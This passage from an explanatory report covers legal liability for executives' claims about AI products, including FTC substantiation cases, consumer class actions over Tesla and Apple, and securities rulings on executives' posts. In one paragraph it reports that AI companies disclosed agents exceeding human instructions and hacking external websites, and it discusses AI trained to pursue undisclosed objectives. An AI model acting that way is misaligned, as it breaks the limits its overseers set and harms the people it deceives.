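The first two questions apply most directly to the bookkeeping post. "By itself" may be true only for firms with very simple accounts, and "You don't need an accountant" compares the agent with a human professional.

The 2023 post was staff advice and never had the force of law. In March 2025, Wired reported that the FTC had removed more than 300 business blog posts from the Biden years, including advice on AI, so a company should not treat the post as the agency's current guidance. The substantiation rule comes from the Commission's interpretation of Section 5 and from decided cases, not from the post, and the Commission has kept applying the rule to AI.

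The FTC's tone has changed more than the law. In September 2024 the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that included DoNotPay. In December 2025 it set aside the order in one of those cases, against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson had dissented from the order before he became chairman. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson thought the agency was stretching its authority by penalizing a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. He was objecting to liability for what customers could do with the product, not for what Rytr had claimed about it, so the reversal does not weaken the substantiation rule.

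Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* nonetheless treated the Rytr reversal as part of a broader retreat in which the FTC had largely stopped suing AI companies over what their products can do. The August 2026 orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms are evidence that the agency had not stopped altogether, although none of the three is a leading AI developer.

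Ferguson took a firmer line on September 25, 2026, when he said the FTC would use its existing powers over AI agents and that the country did not yet need new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Five days later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. The companies had disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded human instructions and hacked external websites, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

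The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls and the handling of consumer data, and nothing made public indicates that it concerns advertising. It could still produce evidence about leaders' remarks. If a chief executive had told hospitals that the company's agents "cannot leave the environment we put them in," the FTC could compare that remark with the company's incident logs. Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the agency can enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. Making a voluntary promise in public does not turn it into law, but a company that tells customers it is keeping the promise is making a factual claim.

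### Claims that failed

Workado sold a detector that was supposed to determine whether AI or a person had written a text. The company advertised it as 98 percent accurate, according to Fisher Phillips' *Government puts AI companies on notice about boastful advertising*. The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

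Workado said its developers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively. Inside Global Tech's *AI content detection company settles FTC allegations of misrepresentations* (2025) identifies the training material as academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. CyberScoop reported that Workado took the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had not built or trained it itself. The model may have performed much better on academic abstracts, but Workado was selling to people who wanted to check other kinds of writing, so it needed evidence about those.

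Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. According to the FTC, the order prohibits the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim. Many AI companies are in a similar position because they build products on other companies' models. The bookkeeping company cannot rely on a model developer's benchmark results if the developer never tested the model on small firms' accounts.

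Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It promoted them as able to detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as phones and keys. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Staff could make the scanners more sensitive, but the false alarm rate then reached as much as 50 percent. Evolv settled without a ruling on the allegations.

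The dispute shows why all the evidence for a claim about AI performance needs to come from the same setting. A more sensitive scanner catches more weapons, but it also stops more students for carrying laptops. Evolv could have had good detection results at one setting and few false alarms at another, but a school has to choose one. The bookkeeping agent has a similar trade-off. It will make few mistakes if a person reviews every doubtful entry, but it will not be closing the books by itself. Without that review, the company can advertise full autonomy but probably not the same accuracy.

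Air AI's claim was the most similar to the bookkeeping post. The company marketed "conversational AI" that it said could make phone calls and replace customer service staff. The FTC sued Air AI and its owners in August 2025, alleging that the technology did not work as promised. The agency also objected to promises about earnings and refunds, so the case is a limited guide to what proof a claim to replace workers needs. In principle, such a claim needs a good deal of proof, because software that handles only routine calls has not replaced a worker who also answers unusual questions, calms angry callers and knows when to ask a manager for help.

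DoNotPay had compared its product with a human lawyer, and the obvious way to check that comparison was to ask lawyers to review the documents it produced. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and that the company had not hired or retained lawyers to do so. The FTC did not need to show that any particular demand letter was bad.

The FTC has not published a count of its AI cases, and the total depends on the definition. At least seven concern what an AI product could do or how well it worked. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) includes four of them: DoNotPay, Evolv, Workado and the facial recognition company IntelliVision. The others involve Air AI, Cox Media Group and accessiBe, which sold a tool for making websites usable by people with disabilities. This count leaves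 out Rytr and several sellers of business opportunities who promised that AI would run profitable online stores.

None of the seven cases appears to rest on a quotation from a leader the FTC named. The DoNotPay complaint comes closest, drawing on interviews with the chief executive on the company's website, but it does not name him. In announcing the other cases, the agency attributed the claims to the companies, or in Air AI's case to the company and its owners together. The reason is probably convenience more than a legal limit. A company's website is easy to capture and plainly belongs to the company, so the agency has little reason to argue about a podcast when the same claim is on the home page. Executives therefore have no clear example of how the FTC would treat a claim that appeared only in a post.

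### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

The FTC's July 2026 proposed policy statement addresses a different kind of claim. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*, earlier initiatives mostly challenged what companies said their AI could do, while this one concerns whether a system secretly pursues goals its users would not expect.

The Commission says AI companies have represented to the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits. It says consumers believe this, and cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not check what AI tells them. The Commission argues that if a company then trains its system to favor an undisclosed objective, such as an ideological one, over a correct answer, the system no longer does what the company promised and the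 company may be deceiving its users.

A company could still pursue other objectives if it disclosed them clearly. According to PPC Land, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, and the disclosure would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the system departed from what users expected. The Commission also argues that Section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to distort accurate outputs, and it singles out Colorado's law on AI discrimination. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address such laws.

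None of the company representations that the Commission cites appears to come from a leader's remark. Sayyed traces them to consumer marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the phrases "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket." The Commission also cites an Anthropic employee's remarks about using AI to address historical injustices, which Fox News reported, but it uses them as evidence of how companies may be training their models, not as a promise to customers.

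Informal remarks could serve the same purpose in a case about product performance. Suppose the bookkeeping company's head of engineering mentions on a podcast that contractors check a third of the accounts before customers see them. That would be very good evidence that the agent does not close the books "by itself," and that people at the company knew it, even though nobody would call the remark advertising.

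Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, accepts much of the legal background, including that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5 and need substantiation for specific claims. He mainly objects that the Commission has assumed a promise that it ought to prove. He regards phrases such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. If the Commission thinks reasonable consumers read such phrases as a specific promise about training, he wants to see surveys or similar evidence for each company.

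He also doubts that the 90 percent figure proves what the Commission needs it to prove. People may accept an answer without checking it and still expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The Commission acknowledges that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this. It has not clearly explained which undisclosed objectives it would object to.

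ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a misunderstanding of how developers build AI systems and of what "accurate" means. A developer can check whether a model gave the right date for a battle, but can't score advice about a marriage the same way, because several answers may be equally good. Sayyed would limit the policy to things people can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

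Other objections concern the proposal's selectiveness. Sayyed notes that the Commission's examples of improper steering all involve left-wing aims, while the proposal exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce certain unlawful content. A user who gets an unexplained safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. Sayyed argues that this imbalance could expose the policy to a First Amendment challenge, since a court might conclude that the government was policing viewpoints. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations ask the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

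Sayyed points out that the FTC cites only one news report, about one employee's remarks, to support the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts. He writes that an agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims should hold its own enforcement policy to a comparable standard.

These objections are strong against a theory based on slogans, but they would be weaker if a chief executive had posted, "We never train it to favor any political view. It just gives you the most accurate answer." That remark is an express claim about how the company trains its model. The company knows what instructions it gave the people who rated the model's answers, and it can test whether the model treats similar political questions differently. It would need that evidence before the post, even if the Commission never adopted its policy.

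The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

### Evidence that arrives late or goes out of date

Suppose the chief executive posts on Monday that the agent closes the books by itself, and the engineers begin their first proper test on Tuesday. A month later, the test shows that the agent succeeds for nearly every firm. The post was still deceptive, because the company had no basis for the claim on Monday.

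A test run after the claim was made can still help the company. In its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the Commission said that it may consider such evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate or how broad an order should be. An agency with limited staff is unlikely to pursue a company whose product works. But the company cannot count on that leniency, and if the test goes badly, it will have made a false claim to thousands of people with no earlier evidence to justify it.

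Executive remarks are at particular risk of being published without proof because they can be made so quickly. Several people usually review an advertisement, and one of them may ask for the test results, but a chief executive can post within seconds of seeing an impressive demonstration. If the company has only a demonstration, the executive can describe just that: "Today it closed the books for our own company without any corrections." Readers can see that this is one result from one firm.

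Evidence can also fail to match the product, because AI companies often test one version of a system and sell another. The tested version may have used more computing power per task than the company can afford to give subscribers, or used tools that customers do not get. If the chief executive writes "our agent scored 95%" under a link to the subscription page, readers will assume they can buy the agent that got that score. The company needs either results for the version on sale or a clear statement that the figures come from a different one.

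The same mismatch can develop after an accurate post. Suppose the company tests its agent in March, truthfully reports the results in April and switches to a cheaper model in June. The dated post can probably stay up, just like old praise for a paint that the manufacturer has since reformulated. But if the chief executive shares the post again in July to attract new subscribers, the company needs tests of the June version to support it.

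A claim that was false when it was made can become true after the model improves. Suppose a post in April says that an AI agent can close a company's books without an accountant, but the agent can't do this until an update in September. The claim is then true for new customers, but it was false for those who subscribed in April, and they may have paid an accountant to correct the agent's work for five months after reading that they no longer needed one.

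## Whether buyers saw the remark and whether it mattered

The FTC can win a deception case by showing that a claim was misleading and material. Customers who want their money back usually also have to connect the claim to their own purchases. This could be the hardest part of the case for the bookkeeping company's subscribers, because many of them may have signed up without seeing the chief executive's post.

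### Who has to prove reliance

Reliance means acting on a statement, for example by paying for a subscription because of it. The FTC does not have to prove reliance to establish deception. Even when it seeks money for buyers, it does not have to prove that each of them relied on the statement. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit presumed that buyers had relied on the seller's claims about heat detectors once the FTC showed that the claims were material, that the seller had spread them widely and that people had bought the product. A post that thousands of people read might count as widely spread, but a reply to one user probably would not.

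Private plaintiffs have more to prove. A customer who sues for fraud must show that he relied on the statement. When the complaint is about a false statement, California's main consumer statutes also require reliance, at least by the customer who brings the case. New York's general consumer statute does not require reliance, but the deception must have caused the buyer's loss. In *Gale v. IBM* (2004), a New York appeals court rejected a claim about faulty hard drives because the buyer had not alleged that he saw the company's statements before he got his drive. A subscriber who found the bookkeeping post only after the agent had failed would have the same problem.

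Competitors don't have to show that they believed the claim, but they must show that it deceived customers. The law firm Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) explains that courts can presume deception if a claim is literally false, which saves the competitor the cost of a consumer survey.

A single customer can prove reliance by testifying. The owner of a hardware store, for example, could say that within two days of reading the post she dismissed her accountant and subscribed to the agent. But few people would sue over the price of a subscription, so customers with small losses usually need a class action, in which one customer sues on behalf of all. A federal court will generally certify a class for damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between members. If the judge would have to ask several thousand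 firms what each had read before subscribing, the court will probably refuse to certify the class.

Under California law, if a company made the same material misrepresentation to everyone in the class, a court can infer that they relied on it without hearing from each of them. This inference requires proof of class-wide exposure, meaning that nearly all the members saw or heard the statement.

### Long advertising campaigns

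The best-known California decision on this problem is *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). Smokers alleged that tobacco companies had misled the public for decades about addiction and disease. In 2004, California voters had changed the state's unfair competition law so that private plaintiffs could sue only if they had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. The trial judge concluded that every smoker in the class would have to meet this requirement, and decertified the class.

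The California Supreme Court reversed, four to three. It held that only the smokers who represented the class had to show that they had relied on the companies' statements. The deception did not have to be their only reason for buying cigarettes, or even the main one. The court also held that a person exposed to a long advertising campaign does not have to identify the advertisements that persuaded them, which few smokers could do thirty years later.

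Suppose the bookkeeping company's chief executive says in posts, interviews and conference talks over three years that the agent needs no accountant. Under the *Tobacco II* rule, a subscriber who followed these remarks might not have to remember which one persuaded them. But the rule does not cover someone who never encountered the campaign. The Ninth Circuit set this limit in *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), a case about advertising for a braking system. Honda had used brochures, dealer materials and television commercials that ran for months, but the court thought the campaign was too short and limited for it to presume that nearly every buyer had seen it.

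The remarks must also carry the same message. In *Mendoza v. Tesla Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2025), plaintiffs relied on six years of statements about Autopilot by Elon Musk and Tesla, but the judge doubted that the statements had a common message. In 2016 Musk had called the system "probably better" than a human driver, and in 2020 he said Tesla's statistics showed that driving with it was safer than driving without it. The first claim could be false even if the second was true. The technology was also changing quickly, so how misleading a statement was could depend on when Musk made it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat several years of remarks about an AI product as one campaign, since the company may have replaced the underlying model many times.

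### Tesla's hardware statement

The most detailed ruling on whether buyers saw an executive's remarks is Judge Rita Lin's August 2025 order in the Tesla buyers' case, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). An appeals court reversed the part of the order that favored the buyers in October 2026, but Lin's reasons for refusing to certify a class over Musk's social media posts are still useful.

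Tesla sold cars directly, without independent dealers, and reached buyers through its website, YouTube, Instagram, newsletters, press conferences, sales events and Musk's personal Twitter account. It did not buy television commercials or magazine advertisements. Thomas LoSavio, who represented the class, based his case on the two claims that Lin had already allowed to go forward, the hardware statement and the promise of a cross-country drive.

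The hardware statement appeared on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 until August 2024. Musk also made it at a press conference, and Tesla repeated it on other web pages, in a blog post, in a newsletter and on an earnings call. Lin acknowledged that these channels might not be enough in a case against an ordinary car manufacturer, but she thought Tesla's way of selling justified a different approach. The Autopilot page was the main source of detailed information about the software, and typically the only written one from Tesla. Buyers could order without visiting the page, but Lin inferred that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read it. She compared the page to a product label, which courts usually assume buyers have seen even though some people never read the packaging.

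Tesla answered with web traffic figures. In December 2019, only about 14,000 of the more than 11 million visitors to its website, or roughly one in 800, visited the Autopilot page. Lin found this unpersuasive because most people who visit a car company's website are not buying self-driving software. Tesla's table did not give the more useful figure, the share of software buyers who saw the page. It also left out several months of data, people using ad blockers, and the Model S and Model X pages, where the statement had sometimes appeared.

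Lin limited the class to the period when the statement was on the website. LoSavio had proposed a start date of January 1, 2016, but Lin chose October 20 of that year because the Autopilot page dated from then. She ended the class period on July 31, 2024, because Tesla removed the statement the following month. She wrote that the other channels alone could not support an inference that the whole class had seen the statement.

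Most of those channels had reached people only once. A driver who bought the software in 2025 might never have heard of a 2016 press conference, and might not have been on the mailing list when Tesla sent its newsletter that November. Earnings calls mainly reach investors. Lin accepted that videos, news articles and word of mouth could reinforce Tesla's message, but only while buyers could also read the claim on Tesla's site.

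### Why Musk's followers were not enough

Musk made the cross-country promise at a press conference in October 2016 and in three tweets, in January 2016, May 2017 and May 2019. The last two tweets were replies to people asking about the demonstration. Musk's account had more than 200 million followers by the time of Lin's order. The 2017 reply had drawn about 300 engagements (typically actions such as likes and reposts), and the 2019 reply about 2,300. LoSavio had no figure for the 2016 tweet. In *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, the law professor Tushnet called the contrast between the followers and the engagements "embarrassing".

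The comparison is a little unfair to LoSavio. Musk had far fewer followers in 2017 and 2019 than in 2025, and many people read a post without liking or sharing it. But this also shows why a follower count is poor evidence of who read an old post. It measures how many accounts could receive future ones. A famous executive's followers include investors, journalists, critics and people who will never buy the product, and many buyers do not follow the account. A reply is also less likely than an ordinary post to appear in followers' feeds.

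Lin found that sporadic posts by a prominent person could not establish class-wide exposure without evidence of their actual reach, and that evidence was missing. LoSavio's marketing expert, Gerald Goldhaber, said the promise was widespread in Tesla's "information environment", but he did not say how many times people had viewed the tweets, or describe the news coverage that followed or any other way buyers might have encountered them.

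The lack of evidence that the promise had ever appeared on Tesla's website counted most against it. LoSavio pointed to a video on the website that showed a car driving itself, with a voice-over saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Lin did not accept this as a version of the promise, because the video did not say that a Tesla would cross the country within a year.

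Some of the missing evidence is now easier to get. Twitter, now X, began showing view counts publicly in December 2022, so anyone suing over a recent post can find out how often people saw it. They would still need to connect those views to purchases. An AI company that sells subscriptions online may have records that help, because its software can track which customers arrived through a link in a post. If 600 of the bookkeeping company's 5,000 subscribers clicked through from the chief executive's post and signed up the same day, a lawyer could propose a class of those 600. That class would leave out people who read the post and subscribed a week later from another device, but exposure would be much easier to prove than for all 5,000 subscribers.

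When a company repeats an executive's remark, the repetition can both tie the remark to the company and show that buyers saw it. If the company puts the chief executive's words on the checkout page, or in an email that every trial user gets before paying, it matters much less who follows the account where the remark was posted.

### Whether the claim mattered

A statement can reach every buyer without affecting their decisions. In California, materiality depends on a reasonable person's view, so the court doesn't have to examine each buyer's motives. Lin found enough evidence that the hardware statement would matter to people buying Full Self-Driving. She did not decide whether the cross-country promise was material, because LoSavio had already failed to show that the class had seen it.

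Lin relied on the opinion of Goldhaber, who reasoned that the speakers were credible because one was Tesla and the other was its chief executive and a leader in the industry. Goldhaber also noted that the message was consistent across several channels, and that the promise was clear and concerned the product's central purpose. Goldhaber had not surveyed consumers, but Lin held that an extensive survey was unnecessary at that stage. Some customers had testified that they regarded the statement as mere puffery, but Lin thought this did little to undermine the evidence because the test is objective.

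Musk's position therefore helped the buyers argue that his remarks were material, although his follower count did not help them show that they had seen those remarks. Executives of AI companies often have the same kind of credibility.

Lin excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, the cheaper package. As Stempel reported, that package's main features did not require full self-driving, so the alleged falsehood was not material to buying it. An AI company with several subscription plans could make a similar argument. If its chief executive posted about an agent that closes the books, a customer who paid only for invoice templates would struggle to explain why the post mattered to that purchase.

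Tesla also argued that its warnings had corrected any false impression. Its website said that self-driving features depended on software validation and regulatory approval, and its manuals and contracts described the technology as driver assistance. Lin replied that a buyer could believe both that the car had the necessary hardware and that the feature would have to wait for regulators. The manuals did not contradict the hardware claim either, because they described what the car could do at the time, while the claim was about what it would be able to do without new equipment.

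Customers of the bookkeeping company would find its warnings more of an obstacle, because the warnings concern the same ability the post describes. If some customers saw a prominent notice at checkout and others did not, the company could also argue that the groups received different messages and so cannot sue together.

Tesla had also changed its hardware several times, and argued that each version would need separate proof that the statement was false. LoSavio's technical expert answered that all the versions shared certain limits, such as sensors that performed poorly in bad weather. The same approach could help customers of AI companies. If every version of an agent needed a person to approve payroll, customers could use that fact to challenge the words "by itself" for all of them, without measuring each model's error rate.

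### The appeal

Tesla appealed the certification order. In March 2026 it told the Ninth Circuit that there was no proof that every class member had seen the hardware statement on its website (Chiem, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify Self-Driving False Ad Class*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, filed a brief supporting the company. LoSavio replied in April that the evidence supported an inference that class members had been exposed to the statement (*Tesla Driver Defends Class Certification Based On Unfair 'Self-Driving' Claims*, Law360, 2026).

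On October 16, 2026, a three-judge panel reversed Lin's certification of all three classes against Tesla, two for damages and one for an order against future claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that the panel found too many individual questions about what customers had seen before buying. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the main difficulty was that people could buy the software without visiting the Autopilot page. Lin had acknowledged this but thought nearly everyone would visit the page anyway.

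Her inference was sensible for a typical buyer, since someone about to spend thousands of dollars on software will probably read what the seller says about it. It is less certain that almost every buyer did, because some may have decided after a test drive, a conversation with a salesperson or a ride in a friend's car. The buyers' lawyers said the panel "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances" of the case, including the statement's importance to Tesla's marketing.

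An awkward consequence of the ruling is that a company gets some protection from class actions by advertising less conventionally. Television advertising leaves a record of when commercials ran and how many people watched them. A company that relies instead on a web page and its chief executive's social media account may persuade just as many buyers, but those buyers will find it harder to prove who saw what. This does not protect the company from the FTC, which does not need a class.

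The panel did not decide whether the hardware statement was false. Its decision is unpublished, so it does not bind courts in other cases, and LoSavio's own claims are still pending. Individual buyers can also sue, and Ehsan notes that the plaintiffs could try to certify a smaller class of people who can show they saw the statement. The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and clarify the standard for deceptive advertising classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

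Even if every buyer saw a claim, a court might not certify a class. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed class certification in *Rusoff v. Happy Group*, a case about eggs labeled "pasture raised" on the carton, where any buyer could see it. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Ninth Circuit reverses class certification in deceptive advertising litigation*, the buyers failed because they had no common proof of deception after the trial court excluded their expert on industry standards. Unlike the Tesla ruling, this one is published. Customers suing over a word such as "autonomous" may likewise need reliable evidence of what it means in the software industry, even if the word appears on every checkout page.

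### Apple's advertising campaign

In *Landsheft v. Apple*, iPhone buyers could cite a more conventional marketing campaign. They alleged that Apple had advertised AI features, under the name Apple Intelligence, that were not yet available. Apple had presented the features at its developer conference on June 10, 2024, and later promoted a more personal version of its Siri assistant in television commercials. In March 2025, it announced that this version of Siri would be late.

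Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement, which the parties filed on May 5, 2026. It covers about 37 million devices bought between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. Troutman reports that eligible buyers could receive $25 to $95 per device. If every owner claimed, each device would receive less than $7, so payments of $25 or more are possible only if most owners do not claim.

The settlement does not establish that Apple broke the law or that every buyer saw the advertising. A company that settles has little reason to keep disputing who saw its ads, because it wants the agreement to cover as many potential claims as possible. But the two cases show why the channel matters, since Apple's customers could point to a national campaign for the phone they bought, while LoSavio had to argue from the layout of a website and a few replies on Twitter.

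In many AI launches, a chief executive announces a feature on stage or in a post, and the marketing department turns the announcement into advertisements the next day. Customers would then do better to base their case on the advertisements and use the executive's remark to show what the company meant by them.

### Remarks in an injury trial

Musk's remarks about Autopilot also featured in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a 2025 federal trial in Miami over a fatal crash. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

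Neither victim had bought the car, so the case did not depend on what either had believed about Tesla's advertising. Angulo and the family of the woman who died argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about its limits. Their lawyers used Musk's public praise of Autopilot as evidence that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee, the driver, testified that he had trusted it too much. Tesla blamed him for the crash, noting that he had overridden the car's cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

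In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible. Its share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors also heard evidence about the car's design and Tesla's handling of crash data, so nobody can say how much of the award was due to Musk's remarks.

In an injury case, an executive's remark can help explain why someone used a product carelessly, even if it persuaded nobody to buy it. Suppose the head of a medical AI company tells an interviewer that doctors no longer need to check its system's prescriptions. If a doctor who heard the interview stops checking and a patient receives the wrong dose, the patient's lawyers could use the remark against the company, even though the patient never heard it and the hospital had bought the system years earlier.

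## How securities law treats executives' posts and AI claims

People who bought the bookkeeping company's shares because of the chief executive's post may never have wanted the agent, so consumer statutes are of little use to them. Securities law gives them a claim that depends on whether the post misled people who trade in the company's securities, not on whether it was advertising or commercial speech. Courts have applied securities law to chief executives' social media posts far more often than consumer law.

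### Rule 10b-5

The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements made "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". Courts read those words broadly. In a 1968 case about a mining company's press release, a federal appeals court held that the statement only had to be made in a way reasonably likely to influence investors, and a boast about a product or a joke about a takeover can meet that standard.

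The word "security" also covers shares in private companies, stock options and many of the notes that start-ups issue to early investors. A founder who exaggerates an AI system's abilities to a few venture capital funds is therefore subject to the same rule as the head of a listed company.

Investors who sue under the rule have to prove six things:

- **A false or misleading statement of material fact.** This resembles the first part of the FTC's deception test, but courts ask what would matter to a reasonable investor, who is assumed to take account of the company's other disclosures.
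- **Scienter.** Investors must show intent to deceive or serious recklessness, which Section 5 does not require.
- **A connection with a trade.** Consumer law asks about the purchase of a product instead.
- **Reliance.** The FTC does not have to prove this, but many buyers do.
- **Economic loss.** A customer's loss is usually some or all of the price paid for the product, while an investor's loss comes from trading at the wrong price.
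- **Loss causation.** The falsehood must have caused the loss, which is hard to show if the share price fell for some other reason.

The SEC does not have to prove the last three.

Scienter is the hardest of the six for most investors, partly because they have to address it at the start of the case. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a 1995 federal law, requires their complaint to contain specific facts that support a strong inference of scienter, one at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, so they depend on former employees, leaks and public records. The FTC, by contrast, can demand documents while it is still investigating.

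An executive's statements can supply some of the missing evidence. In a 2024 ruling on Meta, a federal court accepted that scienter could be inferred when executives had worked directly on the matter or had discussed specific data in a way that suggested they knew about it. Access to internal reports alone was not enough, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025). If the head of the bookkeeping company posts that "errors fell to one percent last month", investors can argue that the executive had seen the error figures, but they would have much less support for that argument if the post said only "It just works".

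Investors can often prove reliance more easily than customers can. If shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflects important public statements and that anyone who traded at that price therefore relied on them indirectly. The company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the statement had no effect on the price. Tesla's car buyers had no such presumption, and their class action failed on appeal because they could not show that they had all seen the same claim. Investors in a private company usually cannot use the presumption either, because their shares do not trade in an efficient market.

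Only people who traded the security that a statement was about can sue under Section 10(b), the statute behind the rule. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal for Lucid Motors, limits Section 10(b) standing* explains that in 2024 the court rejected a suit over statements about Lucid, an electric car company, because the plaintiffs had bought shares in a company that later merged with Lucid, not in Lucid itself. This limit could matter in AI, where many people invest indirectly in leading private developers. Someone who buys a chip maker's shares because an AI developer's chief executive made exaggerated claims about a new model would probably have no claim against the developer under Rule 10b-5.

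### Personal accounts as company channels

On July 3, 2012, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, used his personal Facebook page to congratulate a colleague and mentioned that monthly viewing had "exceeded 1 billion hours for the first time". Netflix had last announced two billion hours for a whole quarter, so the monthly rate had risen by about half. Hastings had not consulted the finance, legal or investor relations departments. Netflix shares, already rising that morning, went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day.

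The SEC investigated Hastings under Regulation FD, which bars selective disclosure, and nobody accused him of saying anything false. When a public company gives important new information to shareholders or market professionals who may trade on it, the company must also make it public. Hastings had more than 200,000 subscribers on Facebook, but Netflix had never told investors to look for company news there.

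The SEC (2013) took no enforcement action but used the case to explain the rule. A company can release important information through social media if it has told investors in advance which accounts to follow. Without that notice, an executive's personal page is unlikely to be an adequate channel, even if it has a large following.

Tesla gave such a notice seven months later. Its *Form 8-K* (2013), a public filing, listed Elon Musk's Twitter account among the places where investors could find information that might be material. This made it easier for Tesla to release news through Musk's account, and harder to argue later that he was speaking only for himself. When investors sued over his 2018 posts about taking Tesla private, the court cited the notice in finding that they had adequately alleged that he was speaking as Tesla's chief executive. According to the law firm Goodwin, the court also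 noted an allegation that Tesla's senior director of investor relations had confirmed what Musk wrote.

Regulation FD does not apply to most private companies. The chief executive of a private AI developer can announce revenue figures on a personal account without violating it, though Rule 10b-5 still applies if the figures are false.

### "Funding secured"

At 12:48 p.m. on August 7, 2018, while the market was open, Musk told more than 22 million Twitter followers: "Am considering taking Tesla private at $420. Funding secured." Later that afternoon he wrote that investor support was "confirmed" and that the deal depended only on a shareholder vote.

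The SEC (2018) alleged in its complaint that Musk had never discussed a price of $420 with anyone who might provide the money. A week earlier he had met representatives of a sovereign wealth fund for 30 to 45 minutes. According to the SEC, they had not discussed how much the fund would invest, what premium shareholders would receive or what approvals the deal would need. Musk had put the chance of a deal at about 50 percent. He had added 20 percent to the share price, which gave $419, and rounded up to $420 because of that number's association with marijuana.

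Twelve minutes after Musk's first post, Tesla's head of investor relations asked Musk's chief of staff whether it was "legit". Nasdaq stopped trading in Tesla's shares for more than an hour and a half, and the shares closed more than 6 percent above their price at the time of the first post.

The SEC alleged that Musk "did not have an adequate basis in fact" for what he wrote, a theory close to the FTC's substantiation rule. But the SEC also had to show scienter, and Musk's estimate of a 50 percent chance was important evidence of scienter because it conflicted with the certainty he expressed in public.

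According to the SEC's complaint, Tesla's chief financial officer had described Musk's Twitter statements as a "strong channel of marketing" and called him a "spokesman" for the company. In a consumer case, those remarks would be strong evidence that Musk used his personal account to market Tesla.

Musk settled two days after the SEC sued. He and Tesla each agreed to pay $20 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The SEC claimed that Tesla lacked adequate controls over Musk's posts. Tesla also had to add two independent directors, set up a board committee, appoint an experienced securities lawyer and oversee all of Musk's communications about the company, according to NYU Law's enforcement database.

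Musk also had to get approval before posting certain information about Tesla. Fortune (2019) reported that he and the SEC soon disagreed about which posts needed approval, and that a judge urged them to remove the ambiguities. Their revised agreement listed specific subjects, such as Tesla's finances and production figures.

In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10 percent of his Tesla shares. A judge found that he had not obtained the approval his settlement required. Musk argued that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech, but an appeals court held that people who settle a case can waive their First Amendment rights, according to Fortune (2023). The Supreme Court declined to hear his challenge, the Journal-News reported. Because these rulings depended on Musk's agreement to the terms, they do not establish that a regulator could impose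 the same requirement on a chief executive who had not agreed to it.

### The 2023 verdict for Musk

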